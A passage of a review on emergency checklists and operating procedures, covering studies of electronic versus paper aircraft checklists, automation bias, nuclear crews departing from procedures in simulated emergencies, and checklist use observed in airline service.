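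Barron had expected the tablet to improve flying because it demands less attention, but the results were mixed at best. During the landing-gear emergency, pilots using paper kept their altitude within a range of about 200 feet on average, compared with about 311 feet for those using the tablet. In the other emergency, the tablet group banked too steeply less often, and the groups did not differ significantly in altitude, heading or pitch.

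A commercial agreement with the aircraft's manufacturer prohibited changes to the wording, so both groups read the same text. Barron recorded 20 cases of poor or confusing wording across the two groups. An ambiguous instruction led one pilot from the right checklist to the wrong one. Another left out a step after misinterpreting "reset", although the checklist defined it. Some pilots skimmed or skipped the notes to get back to flying. Barron concludes that improving the wording, and mounting the checklist where the pilot can see it without looking down, would probably do more for safety than a better interface.

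The comparison has several weaknesses. The tablet was strapped to the pilot's leg while the handbook was loose in the cockpit, so some of the difference comes from where the checklist was. Barron discarded the landing-gear data of two tablet users because they had taken incorrect checklist actions and the supervisor had intervened. The zeros in the table therefore mean that no tablet user lost their place or did a step out of order, although two did make other mistakes. Barron also helped record the errors, and each group had 10 pilots, fewer than the 26 that the planning calculation called for.

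Putting a checklist on a screen does not by itself make people faster or more accurate. In *Evaluation of Digital Checklists for Command and Control Operations*, McClernon, Finomore and colleagues had 21 US Air Force cadets complete a 16-item security checklist on paper, in a scrolling document on a laptop, or in the same document with links to the relevant sections. The scrolling version was the slowest and the least popular. The linked version was about as fast as paper, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. None of the versions tracked the current step, however, and the cadets were not under the pressure of an emergency. Screens did better in a 1998 study that Myers describes, where 20 Boeing 747 crew members searched for information and calculated aircraft performance. They gave about 30% more correct answers on a screen than on paper, and took half as long.

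### Letting the aircraft do the steps

An aircraft that can detect whether a switch is in the right position could in principle also move the switch. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) describes a checklist built at Delft University of Technology that does this. When the pilot presses a button, the system carries out every sensed item, allowing half a second for each switch. It also runs the timers and calculates the landing distance. A progress bar shows how far the system has got, and the pilot can stop it at any time.

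The designers left some steps to the pilot, including any that no sensor can confirm, that require both pilots' agreement, that use a guarded switch or that are irreversible, such as disconnecting a generator. The display shows only these steps and the notes, but the pilot can open the complete checklist.

Twelve airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 tested the system in a simulated cockpit. Six used the automated checklist and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. Each pilot faced an electrical failure, which brought up twelve checklists within a few seconds, and a hydraulic leak, which brought up only one long checklist. They acted as the pilot monitoring, so they did not have to fly the aircraft.

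| Median | Boeing 787 copy | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on checklists, electrical failure | 729 s | 501 s | −31.3% |
| Time on checklists, hydraulic leak | 322 s | 187 s | −42.0% |
| Time to choose an airport, electrical failure | 475 s | 233 s | −50.9% |
| Time to choose an airport, hydraulic leak | 329 s | 158 s | −52.0% |

Linskens and colleagues report all four reductions as statistically significant, but their tests were one-sided and looked only for a gain in speed. A two-sided test, which also allows for the automated system being slower, doubles the p-values to between 0.065 and 0.093, so none of the four results is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The total time to deal with each emergency, including thinking between checklists, fell by 28 and 31 per cent, but these reductions were not significant even on the one-sided test. The speed-up is probably real, since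 the automation removes work, but with six pilots in each group its size is uncertain.

Neither workload ratings nor the pilots' ratings of their own situational awareness differed significantly, though the median awareness rating was lower with automation in both emergencies. A group of six is too small to show that awareness was unaffected. All the pilots who used the automation wanted more feedback about what it had done.

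Linskens and colleagues chose not to measure accuracy, so the experiment could not detect an increase in errors. They left accuracy out because neither display marks a checklist complete until every step is correct, and because pilots may sometimes override a step on purpose. They also did not consider over-reliance on the automation, which never failed during the experiment, and the instructions required pilots in the automation group to use it.

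After the electrical failure, the checklists directed the pilots to land at the nearest suitable airport. The only approach available there relied on the aircraft's own navigation equipment instead of a radio beam from the runway. Some airlines prohibit that kind of approach after such a failure and others allow it, but the checklists do not mention the issue. Video recordings and interviews showed that no pilot in either group had considered whether the approach was still permitted, although the pilots without the automated system took twice as long to decide.

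Reitsma continued in this direction with a 2025 dissertation at Delft, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*.

Etherington and colleagues at NASA tried shortening the checklist without automating it. They removed the notes that listed what had failed and showed the same information in a diagram of the affected system. Twelve airline crews handled a hydraulic failure and a blocked airspeed tube in a simulated Boeing 737, all using ordinary interactive checklists first and then the diagrams and shorter checklists. The crews responded significantly better with the diagrams, though part of the improvement may come from practice. Linskens and colleagues cite a later test from the same NASA programme, in which shorter checklists and diagrams cut times by 25 per cent for an airspeed failure and 30 per cent for a hydraulic one.

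### When the display replaces looking

NASA tested a possible drawback of electronic checklists before Boeing's went into service. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared three versions in a simulator, with twelve crews from one major airline flying a routine trip of four short legs. One group used paper. In the "manual-sensed" version, the crew had to acknowledge each item before the display counted it as complete. In the "automatic-sensed" version, the display marked items complete without any action from the crew, much as the 777's sensed items do. Degani and Palmer reported evidence that a display that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring may have a disadvantage.

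In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) analysed a simulated engine shutdown with a paper checklist and two electronic versions, and compared crews who did the steps from memory with crews who read them. They concluded that crews gather less information when the procedure becomes more automatic, and that this may lead to dangerous errors. A procedure can become more automatic when pilots perform the steps from memory, or when they judge the state of a system by what the checklist indicates instead of looking at the system. The problem can therefore occur without screens, and an airline that requires dozens of memory items may encourage it.

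The figures usually cited for this experiment come from later accounts. Aviation Today reported in 2000, without naming the study, that 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with paper. It did not explain whether the shutdown was a mistake. Automation researchers have written that it was, because the checklist pointed to the wrong engine and other cockpit instruments contradicted it.

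The percentages are less reliable than they appear because the study had only twelve crews. If the crews were divided evenly between the three versions, each group had four, and 75 against 25 per cent means three crews against one. Even if the checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in four (17 in 70). The result is a reason to look for the effect, but it cannot show how common the effect is.

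Larger experiments have found the same effect, though with simpler tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid that prompted them about events and recommended responses. All the students tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

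Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. All but one student did so at least once. They followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

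Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the prompt was right, and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was missing or wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall once roughly one event in five had a missing or wrong prompt. This assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as heavily and that all mistakes are equally serious, which is not true in an aircraft.

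Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which the alerting display gave professional pilots a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indications of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Why both sets of results can be true

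A pilot working through a paper checklist has to keep their place, confirm that each switch or system is in the required state, and notice if the checklist does not fit the aircraft's condition. An electronic checklist takes over placekeeping almost completely, so Barron's counts of 17 and 0 are about what one would expect. Sensed items take over much of the confirming. The display has no line for whether the checklist fits, and pilots probably get much of the information they need to judge that while looking at the instruments to confirm the other lines. If green lines make looking unnecessary, pilots may be less likely to notice a contradiction.

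Boorman's replay and the NASA experiment therefore measured different situations. At Detroit, the crew should have set the flaps and omitted the step. In the NASA engine scenario, a crew could complete every step in order, with every switch in the right position, but for the wrong engine. Boorman selected accidents in which crews might have made checklist errors, so the sample contains many cases like Detroit, and the formula cannot subtract cases like the NASA scenario.

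In the same session, the aid helped Skitka's students when it was right and hurt their performance when it was wrong. Its benefit therefore depends on how often the display is wrong and how bad the consequences are when it is. In ordinary flying, a sensor that reads a switch is very rarely wrong, so a pilot who relies on it loses little. After a serious failure, the alerts that select the checklist are more likely to be wrong, because the same fault may have affected their sensors.

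In a simulator session with two recently certified airliners, Etherington and colleagues blocked the airspeed tubes one at a time. Neither aircraft alerted the pilots when the first tube failed. After the third blockage, one displayed a caution that its standby airspeed indicator had failed, although that was the only indicator still correct. The automation stayed engaged and followed the false readings, and in a descent it kept adding power until the aircraft exceeded its design speed. A checklist chosen from that caution would direct the crew to distrust the one correct instrument, and having the checklist track every line would not help them discover the mistake.

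One way to keep pilots involved is to make them acknowledge each sensed line, as in NASA's manual version, although a pilot can press a button without looking at anything else. Another is to have them call out the state of the system aloud. Myers notes that, under the FAA's 1996 guidance on electronic checklists, some callouts may still be needed to keep the whole crew aware of the aircraft's state.

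## Simulated emergencies that the procedure does not fit

Most experiments on format give people a correct procedure and count how often they depart from it. That method does not work when the procedure is incomplete, because departing from it may then be the best response. To study such cases, researchers have designed emergencies that the procedure's writers did not fully foresee and run them on training simulators.

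Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied simulated emergencies that the procedures did not fit. They did the work for the NRC at two plants with pressurised-water reactors. The plants included two emergencies in their regular retraining, and up to 11 crews at each plant took part, which gave 38 cases to analyse. Half the crews were working shifts at the time, and the rest were administrative staff who kept up their operating licences. The researchers asked the crews to use anything they would have in the real plant. They then searched the video recordings for actions that no procedure step called for, such as checking a gauge to test an idea.

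Each plant ran its own variant of each emergency.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Where the procedures fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, plant 1 | Reactor water leaks into a connected system, and a pipe there bursts in the auxiliary building | A step requires the crew to find and isolate the leak but does not explain how |
| Leak, plant 2 | The same leak breaks a heat exchanger and spreads into another cooling system | The crew cannot always reach the procedure for this kind of leak, which does not cover the spread anyway |
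| Lost heat sink, plant 1 | The steam generators lose all feedwater, and a pressurizer relief valve leaks although it reads closed | Nothing covers the leaking valve, and a vague caution leaves the crew to decide when to start safety injection |
| Lost heat sink, plant 2 | The same, but the crew restores feedwater | The crew returns to a procedure with steps that would cut the feedwater off again |

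The connected system in the leak scenarios is the low-pressure residual heat removal system. Its relief valve discharges into a tank inside the containment building. When the tank bursts, radiation alarms sound in that building, as they would after an ordinary pipe break there. The procedures therefore lead the crew to the loss-of-coolant guideline.

### How crews found the leak

At the first plant, an alarm for high pressure in the heat removal system sounded among many others at about the time the reactor tripped. Five of the 11 crews noticed it. All five then checked the system's gauges, although no step in the procedure required it, and four of them identified the problem early. Four of the six crews that missed the alarm did not identify the problem until an instructor, playing an operator in the auxiliary building, phoned them with the answer or a strong clue.

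By the end, eight crews had a single explanation for the radiation in both buildings. One knew only that something was wrong in the heat removal system, and two believed there were two separate leaks. Five crews had started with an implausible explanation. Three of them replaced it with a better one, each time suggested by someone other than the person who had proposed the original.

One crew that had missed the alarm got no clue from the instructor. When they reached the step about finding the leak, they gathered round the piping diagrams and suspected the line that drains the coolant pumps' seals. They decided that closing it would do no harm and closed it as a test, but the pressure kept falling. The operator reading the procedure then asked which alarm had come first, and the alarm printout led them to the heat removal system.

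They could stop such a leak by closing a valve on the system's discharge side, but this would disable part of the emergency cooling during a loss of coolant. An operator pointed out that the reactor's pressure was still too high for the pump to inject water, so the plant did not need the pump yet. The supervisors checked with the duty manager before the crew closed the valve.

Ten of the 11 crews considered closing this valve, each prompted by its own assessment of the situation rather than by a step in the procedure. Six closed it at once and four delayed, three of which gave the lack of procedural guidance as their reason. Four crews also chose to consult the separate procedure for this kind of leak, although the loss-of-coolant procedure did not refer them to it. These crews were generally cautious about departing from the procedure, and they looked for another written procedure when they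 could.

### When their explanation changed what they did

Shortly before the step about finding the leak in the loss-of-coolant procedure, the crew checks whether the pressure in all the steam generators is "stable or increasing". If it is not, the crew goes back to step 1. This check is meant to detect a leak in the steam or feedwater pipes, but the pressure also falls when the crew cools the plant on purpose.

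Six crews reached this step with falling pressure, and five of them treated the pressure as stable and went on. The operators in one crew attributed the fall to the combined effect of feeding the steam generators at the maximum rate and cooling the reactor with cold injection water. "We have no indication of a faulted steam generator, that is the point," the operator reading the procedure said. Taken literally, the step would have sent them back through the procedure and delayed the cooldown they needed. But training and the background documents had already taught crews to read the step this way, so they were applying a purpose they knew, and the result does not show that they could have worked it out during an emergency.

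Similar reasoning misled two crews at the second plant. After restoring feedwater, the crews there returned to the reactor-trip procedure, where some steps no longer suited the plant. Most crews recognised this and did not follow those steps. Some of the steps called for safety injection if coolant conditions were poor, so the crews had to decide whether the cooldown explained the poor conditions. Two crews decided that it did and left the injection off, although the relief valve was leaking. The explanation was correct for the steam generators, but here it accounted for only part of the loss of pressure.

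At the first plant, where feedwater never returned, most crews did not use the discretion they had. An earlier step had blocked the automatic start of safety injection, and a caution stated that the crew might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Injection would have made up for the leaking valve but could have delayed the recovery of feedwater. Roth and colleagues found that most crews did not realise the decision was theirs and that few weighed the two goals. Most let conditions worsen until they met a criterion with more explicit guidance.

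In each of the four scenarios, at least one crew, about a tenth of the total, had trouble identifying the problem and acting on it. The researchers chose the scenarios because the procedures did not fit them, so the study cannot show how often such situations arise. It also had no comparison group told to follow every step literally.

### Departures from the procedure at Halden

Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, reviews three studies that make this comparison more directly, all using the Halden project's full-scale simulator. Massaiu calls a decision autonomous when the procedure does not direct it, for example when a crew takes an action early, adds an action, or moves to another procedure without meeting the stated condition.

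In the largest study, 14 Swedish crews faced a broken steam generator tube without the usual radiation readings. A 1993 event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona inspired the scenario. The radiation monitors there were not in alarm either time the crew reached the diagnostic step. The Palo Verde crew's training in strict compliance with procedures reinforced their decision not to repeat the steps that check for a broken tube. They eventually chose to enter a function restoration guideline, which gave them another chance to diagnose the leak, and they brought the plant to a safe state.

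In the simulator, nine of the 14 crews moved to the tube-rupture procedure without meeting the written condition for doing so. Across the study's two difficult emergencies, crews that made their own decisions mostly succeeded, while those that strictly followed the procedures mostly failed, typically because they exceeded the researchers' time limits.

Some people in the industry dismissed this as peculiar to Swedish plants, which allow crews more latitude. Halden therefore tested five crews from three American plants, where strict adherence is the norm. The scenarios included a total loss of heat sink and a leak into a connected system that no action in the EOPs could isolate. Massaiu lists 13 things that crews did beyond the procedure to understand or stop the leak, such as sending someone to inspect the pipes.

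| | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Crew 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak: activities beyond the procedure (of 13) | 12 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Lost heat sink: minutes cooling by high-pressure injection | 57 | 96 | 137 | 118 | 73 |
| Lost heat sink: problems from the emergency water tanks discharging | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lost heat sink: excessive cooling that threatened the reactor vessel | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

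Crews 3 and 4 followed the procedures most strictly and had the most trouble late in the lost-heat-sink scenario. Overall, the stricter crews also had avoidable radioactive releases and smaller safety margins, and were not consistently faster.

Following the procedure strictly also caused problems that the researchers had not planned. In a scenario with broken tubes, the procedure required crews to send staff to measure radiation on the steam generators' sampling lines. The staff phoned the control room to ask for the sampling valves to be opened. One crew decided to wait until the procedure's condition for opening them was met, then forgot, and never got the reading, which could have corrected their diagnosis.

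However, the study may overstate the harm of strict adherence. The researchers designed the scenarios so that following the procedures literally would fail at critical points, and the study included only five crews. Massaiu also notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so strict adherence may partly be a result of poor performance rather than its cause.

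The remaining study gives the best evidence on how often departures help. Six Swedish crews worked through four scenarios, and the researchers counted every intentional action that the current step did not direct. About 60 per cent of these actions had positive consequences for the plant. Crews that departed more often did not perform better or worse overall, but higher-rated crews made a larger share of successful departures. The researchers attributed the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

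A success rate of 60 per cent supports some departures from procedures, but not departing from them in general. The rate weights each decision equally, so several helpful actions could hide one that did serious damage. It also does not show what would have happened if the crew had followed the step.

Simulator training usually covers only about the first hour of an emergency, when the guidance is most detailed. Massaiu found that crews had to do more of their own interpretation later on, when the procedures became less specific. The shift technical advisor, a post the industry created after Three Mile Island, was meant to help by adding engineering expertise and an independent view. But researchers have often observed advisors helping the crew to comply with the procedures instead of analysing the event themselves. An advisor who follows the same procedure as the crew may therefore do little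 to help them notice that it does not fit the event.

### Airspeed checklists and steps that pilots did not understand

The checklist for unreliable airspeed works because an aircraft at a known weight, nose angle and engine power settles at a predictable speed, so pilots can tell which indicator to trust. In the Boeing 737 simulator study by Etherington and colleagues, pilots struggled with this checklist even though their airlines had trained them for the failure. The checklist gave them one set of values for nose angle and power and soon afterwards another, without explaining why. It also gave no guidance on letting the aircraft stabilise after each change, so a pilot could compare the indicators too soon and reject the correct one.

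In *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues summarise three other NASA experiments, in which 34 airline crews dealt with failures of airspeed and other systems. They report that most pilots deviated from the checklist at a particular step because they did not understand it. They do not name the step or say how many pilots deviated, so the finding rests on their general observation of the crews.

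The pilots departed from their checklist because they did not know what the step was meant to achieve, whereas the reactor crews departed from the steam-pressure step because they knew its purpose and could tell that its literal wording did not suit the plant. A study that only counted deviations would record both as the same kind of error.

Acting before opening the checklist was also risky. In the 737 study, a blocked tube made the captain's airspeed reading climb and set off a false overspeed warning. One of the 12 crews responded by descending before looking at the checklist or the system diagram, and the aircraft then actually exceeded its speed limit.

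Etherington and colleagues describe a similar mistake by the crew of a corporate jet in 1991. The captain's airspeed reading had been faulty on the previous flight. This time the first officer's reading rose until the overspeed warning sounded, and the crew reduced power. The captain's reading correctly fell, but the crew assumed it was wrong again, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered. Checking airspeed against pitch and power does not depend on which instrument the crew already distrusts.

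The system diagram that replaced the checklist's explanatory notes also showed which pitch and power to set. In the 737 study, crews with the diagram finished the shortened airspeed checklist in a median of 2.5 minutes, while crews with the standard checklist took 6.6. Five of the six crews with the diagram declared an emergency, compared with two of six with the standard checklist. Etherington and colleagues also thought that crews in the later experiments understood the failures better, but they based this on watching the crews and on pilots' comments. The measurements mainly show that the crews were faster.

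### Strict adherence or understanding

The argument for strict adherence is that crews can act on a wrong diagnosis, as they did at Three Mile Island. Symptom-based procedures reduce that danger because the crew does not have to identify the cause. Edward Frederick, one of the operators at Three Mile Island, later said that no operator should ever have to face a situation that an engineer had not already analysed.

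Roth and colleagues separate two versions of this view, which Massaiu develops further. In the more ambitious version, procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so gaps should be fixed by rewriting the text. In the more modest version, a procedure will sometimes be slow or clumsy, but it will prevent damage to the core, and improvising adds the risk of a wrong action.

The simulator results partly support both. Two crews persuaded themselves not to use safety injection while a valve was leaking, and up to 40 per cent of the departures from procedure in the Swedish study did not help. Writers can also close particular gaps, as Westinghouse had done by the time Roth and colleagues published, by adding a direct link from the loss-of-coolant guideline to the one for leaks into connected systems. But the American crews at Halden later faced a leak of the same general kind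 that they could not isolate with the EOPs, which suggests that writers will not find every gap in advance.

A more modest defense of strict procedure-following is harder to refute. Massaiu reports delays, releases and lower margins among the strict crews, but a defender could accept these if strictness prevents worse mistakes. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare how often each approach leads to core damage, and serious outcomes are too rare to measure in studies of five or six crews.

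The opposing view is that a crew must know what a step is for to notice that it does not fit. The steam-pressure step, the return to the reactor-trip procedure and the difficulties of the strict crews at Halden all support this view. The strongest objection is that understanding can be partial, as it was for the two crews who blamed the cooldown for a leak. Knowing a step's purpose is not enough if the crew stops looking once it has an explanation. The crew with the piping diagrams did better because they acted on their explanation in a way that could show it was wrong.

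When the procedure does not cover an event, the evidence favours acting on the crew's own understanding of it, provided that the crew has enough engineering knowledge and tests its explanation. The evidence does not show that crews should depart from procedures as freely in the emergencies they regularly train for. The Swedish crews followed the procedures more closely in those emergencies, and none of these studies set out to measure whether departures help when the procedure fits. In practice, a crew may not know at first whether the procedure fits.

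### Purpose, entry conditions and exit conditions

None of these studies tested the same procedure with and without the reasons for its steps, so any conclusions about format are inferences. They do show where crews needed information that the procedure did not contain.

Stating the purpose of a step would help most where the same reading can have a harmless or a dangerous cause. The steam-pressure step could begin "Check for a steam or feedwater leak". That one line would give every crew the reason for the step, which these crews had to remember from training. An algorithmic flowchart makes such reasons harder to see because it separates an action from the conditions behind it. But stating the purpose of every step would lengthen the procedure. A pilot in the NASA experiments complained that objectives "are not always needed" and that reading every line took too much time.

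Entry conditions determine whether a crew that suspects a problem can start the right procedure. The condition for entering the tube-rupture procedure depended on radiation readings that were missing, and nine Swedish crews had to override it. By contrast, Boeing's *767 Operations Manual* (1999) has an airspeed checklist that pilots can start when they only suspect that the airspeed indication is wrong. It lists possible signs of a fault, any one of which is enough. One is simultaneous overspeed and stall warnings, which might otherwise confuse the crew because they contradict each other. The loss-of-coolant procedure at Three Mile Island did not indicate that a few of its symptoms might be enough. With a looser condition, some crews will start the checklist unnecessarily, but this matters little if its first actions are safe whether or not there is a fault.

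Exit conditions caused trouble when crews left one procedure for another or had to abandon a course of action. "If conditions degrade" did not specify a reading or make clear who should decide, and most crews waited for a criterion that did. A numerical threshold would have prompted them to act sooner, though a badly chosen one would create a new gap. After feedwater returned, crews had to judge which steps of the earlier procedure would undo their work. Westinghouse's users' guide warned that this could happen and that crews would need to use judgement. A short warning at the point of return, naming the equipment now supplying the water, would have given crews the same information when they needed it.

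## Procedures and checklists observed in service

Inspectors and reviewers look for faults in the procedures that plants and airlines already use, whereas in simulator studies researchers choose the emergency. A few observers have also sat in cockpits on ordinary flights to see what pilots do with their checklists.

### Reactor procedures before and after the rewrite

After Three Mile Island, the NRC hired a consulting firm to judge how usable the plants' procedures were. Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, assessed the procedures that nine plants had for a small leak of reactor coolant. Such procedures could exceed 100 steps, and a typical operator seldom practised any one emergency procedure more than once a year. The consultants sorted the faults into 11 classes, about half of which concern layout:

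- Layout: poorly presented decisions with several conditions, commands hidden inside cautions and notes, cautions placed away from the step they apply to, actions without headings to group them, unnecessary explanation among the steps, and a last page that does not look like the last page.
- Missing or unclear information: actions that the writer did not break down into steps, no control positions or indicator values, names that differ from the labels on the panel, missing or inadequate worksheets, and too little provision for verifying the work.

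A flowchart might untangle a decision with several conditions, but no layout can supply a valve position that the writer left out.

Fuchs and colleagues also listed the errors an operator could make and traced each to a lack of information, a lack of attention or both. An operator lacks information when the procedure omits the facts needed at that moment or expresses them badly, or when the operator has forgotten them. Lack of attention means that the operator has the facts but does not apply them because of distraction or low motivation.

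| Error | Lack of information | Lack of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the signal that there is an emergency | | Yes |
| Deciding that there is no emergency, or opening the wrong procedure | Yes | |
| Omitting a step, or doing steps in the wrong order | Yes | Yes |
| Misreading an indicator, or using the wrong control | Yes | Yes |
| Making a wrong decision | Yes | |

The consultants inferred these causes from earlier research, plant visits and their own experience with written instructions, and did not count errors. Some of these inferences are doubtful. The operators at Three Mile Island made the wrong decision even though their gauges showed the falling pressure, so their error is hard to attribute to a lack of information.

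The scheme helps show which errors a better page can reduce. According to Fuchs and colleagues, procedures have a direct effect only when operators are carrying out prescribed steps. The consultants relied on training operators to remember which alarm went with which document so that they would find the right procedure. Symptom-based procedures later made that memory much less important.

By the late 1980s the plants had rewritten their EOPs, and the NRC sent inspectors to 29 of them. It published the results in 1989 as NUREG-1358. Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, in *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, summarise what the inspectors found. There were still numerous problems, and most of them came from four parts of the process:

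| Part of the process | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Writers' guide (the plant's own rules for wording and layout) | Vague or no guidance on some types of step, no standard for readability, little input from operators. Some plants wrote the guide after the procedures |
| Production | No team approach at some plants, and copies that were unreadable or incomplete |
| Checking | Some plants tested the procedures incorrectly or not at all |
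| Training | Some plants did not train operators correctly on the new procedures |

The NRC had asked for these guides so that plants would apply sound rules from the start, but a guide written after a plant's procedures cannot have shaped them. The 29 plants included both pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, but the summary does not divide the faults by layout, so it gives no reason to prefer text or flowcharts. The faults do make plants harder to compare, because a plant with a good layout may have copied it badly or skipped the testing.

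Ostrom and colleagues tried to avoid these faults in new emergency operating procedures for the Advanced Test Reactor, a US government research reactor in Idaho. Their team included operators, trainers, procedure writers and human factors specialists. They considered text and flowcharts, and chose two-column text largely because operators would accept it more readily.

Writing the procedures revealed problems that the draft guide had not covered. Some sequences had no entries in the right-hand column for several pages, so the team switched to a single column there, with notes at the start and end to warn the reader. Operators also asked for IF and THEN to begin separate lines instead of running together in one sentence. The team accepted this change because it made the procedures easier to read, rather than on the basis of measured reductions in errors. Ostrom and colleagues acknowledge that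 most advice on writing procedures is "good practice" that nobody has proved by experiment.

### Checklists on ordinary flights

Within 15 months in the late 1980s, US investigators named checklist misuse as a probable cause of three airline accidents, including the one at Detroit. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) began by studying the printed card as a display. They soon decided that the card's design was a superficial part of the problem, and that they also had to explain why some pilots misused checklists or did not use them.

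Degani and Wiener studied normal checklists, which crews use in routine flight rather than in emergencies. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, from a spare seat in the cockpit. All the crews worked for one US airline, and none knew what the observers were studying. Degani and Wiener also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven airlines.

The usual method is called challenge and response. The pilots first set up the aircraft, and then one reads out each item on the card. The other looks at the item, confirms its state and answers, while the reader looks up to cross-check. Done properly, this gives every item a second check by both pilots.

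| Prescribed method | What some pilots did | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the items from the card | Recited them from memory, in some cases at night with no light on the card | Protection against forgetting an item |
| The reader cross-checks each answer | Kept looking at the card | The second person's check |
| Look at the item before answering | Answered at once, especially in the busy minutes before landing | The check of the item's actual state |
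| Read and answer one item at a time | Called several items together and answered them together | A reliable order, with nothing left out |
| Set the switches first, then verify them | Set the switches while reading the list | The second look at each switch |
| Announce that the checklist is complete | Said nothing, or mumbled | The other pilot's knowledge that it is finished |

Some pilots seemed to know that their method was weak. They gave all the answers quickly and then looked over the items, which works only if nothing interrupts them. Degani and Wiener cite research on nuclear plant operators who shared one of the habits in the table, performing several steps and then ticking them all off at once.

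Interruptions cause trouble even for pilots who follow the method. Several airlines required a pilot interrupted partway through a checklist to call out "hold" and the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did so, which left them to remember where they had stopped.

In 1983 a Republic Airlines jet lost power in both engines at 35,000 feet over Utah. The wing tanks had run dry while the centre tank, whose pumps were off, still held enough fuel for the rest of the flight. During take-off a knob had come off the autopilot and distracted the pilots, and the captain had called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer planned to do part of it and wait, but then had to change radio frequency, and later thought this was probably how the pumps stayed off. The crew switched on all the pumps as they descended, and both engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

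An electronic checklist that keeps the crew's place would probably have helped crews who lost track of theirs. It would do less for pilots who answered without looking, and a clearer typeface would do nothing for those who left the card in its slot. Degani and Wiener describe these habits with words such as "often" and "several" and do not give rates. An observer can see a pilot answer without looking, but learning how often a different format would have prevented it requires watching similar crews use that format on similar flights. Neither their study nor the inspections of reactor procedures made that comparison.

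It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to emergencies. Degani and Wiener note that pilots very rarely use an emergency checklist on a passenger flight and know how much depends on it, so they may be less inclined to take the shortcuts that come with routine. But they have much less practice with it and usually have more to do at the same time.

### Emergency checklists at seven airlines

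Burian's 2014 review for NASA is the most detailed study of emergency checklists in service. Seven North American airlines supplied the 11 sets of checklists and answered questions about them. Burian did not watch pilots use the checklists, so the review identifies what could make them hard to use but cannot show how often pilots had trouble.

The first difficulty is finding the checklist. Between 35 and 76 checklists in each set, or 13 to 36 per cent, were for conditions that trigger no alert of their own, so pilots have to remember that the checklist exists and look for it. Some airlines made this easier by listing the same checklist under two titles, such as "Airspeed Unreliable" and "Unreliable Airspeed". Others made it harder with handbooks that were difficult to search. Two had no tabs or divider pages and did not group checklists by aircraft system. Another had its index at the very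 back, and the index gave only the section, so the pilot had to search a second list there for the page.

Airlines flying the same aircraft differed in what they required pilots to memorise. For unreliable airspeed on the Airbus A320, one airline had 11 memory items, another had one and the third had none. For a cabin-altitude warning on the Boeing 737, one airline had 3 and another had 10. Some of the variation may come from how airlines label items, because three handbooks had a middle category of urgent actions that pilots might read from a card. But when one airline introduced such a card for its 737s, it also revised the checklists and cut the memory items from 70 to 30. Burian found no research that would help an airline decide which items pilots need to memorise.

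For an earlier paper, Burian interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, and watched a similar number of pilots in simulator training. Their experiences often contradicted what checklist designers seemed to expect:

- Designers expected pilots to do arithmetic under stress. One table required crews to multiply the landing distance by a number between 1.1 and 1.725, depending on which system had failed. Some crews struggled, and instructors occasionally suggested that they just double the distance.
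- Designers expected pilots to have time to read. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines jet at 24,000 feet. The crew did all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, largely from memory, and opened the handbook once, to look up a landing speed.
- Designers expected the actions to work. In 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 finished every relevant checklist, but still had trouble with the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that keeps the nose level. They went on troubleshooting, which seems to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed.

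The Aloha crew would not have had time to read 17 checklists, whatever their layout. A checklist writer could address the Alaska crew's problem, for instance by adding a caution against further troubleshooting once the listed actions have failed.

Burian's 2014 review found similar gaps in the checklists for hydraulic failure. Most modern airliners have three hydraulic systems, which move the control surfaces and landing gear, but none of the 11 sets had a checklist for losing all three. US rules class a failure as extremely improbable if its chance is about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Burian thinks engineers probably put the loss of all three systems in that class, but it happened on United Airlines flight 232 in 1989.

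The checklists for losing two systems covered only failures in flight. One pilot reported that a hydraulic warning light came on while the aircraft was taxiing. The crew completed the checklist and asked for a tow, but the aircraft began to move, its brakes did not work, and it rolled into the grass.

### When both engines fail

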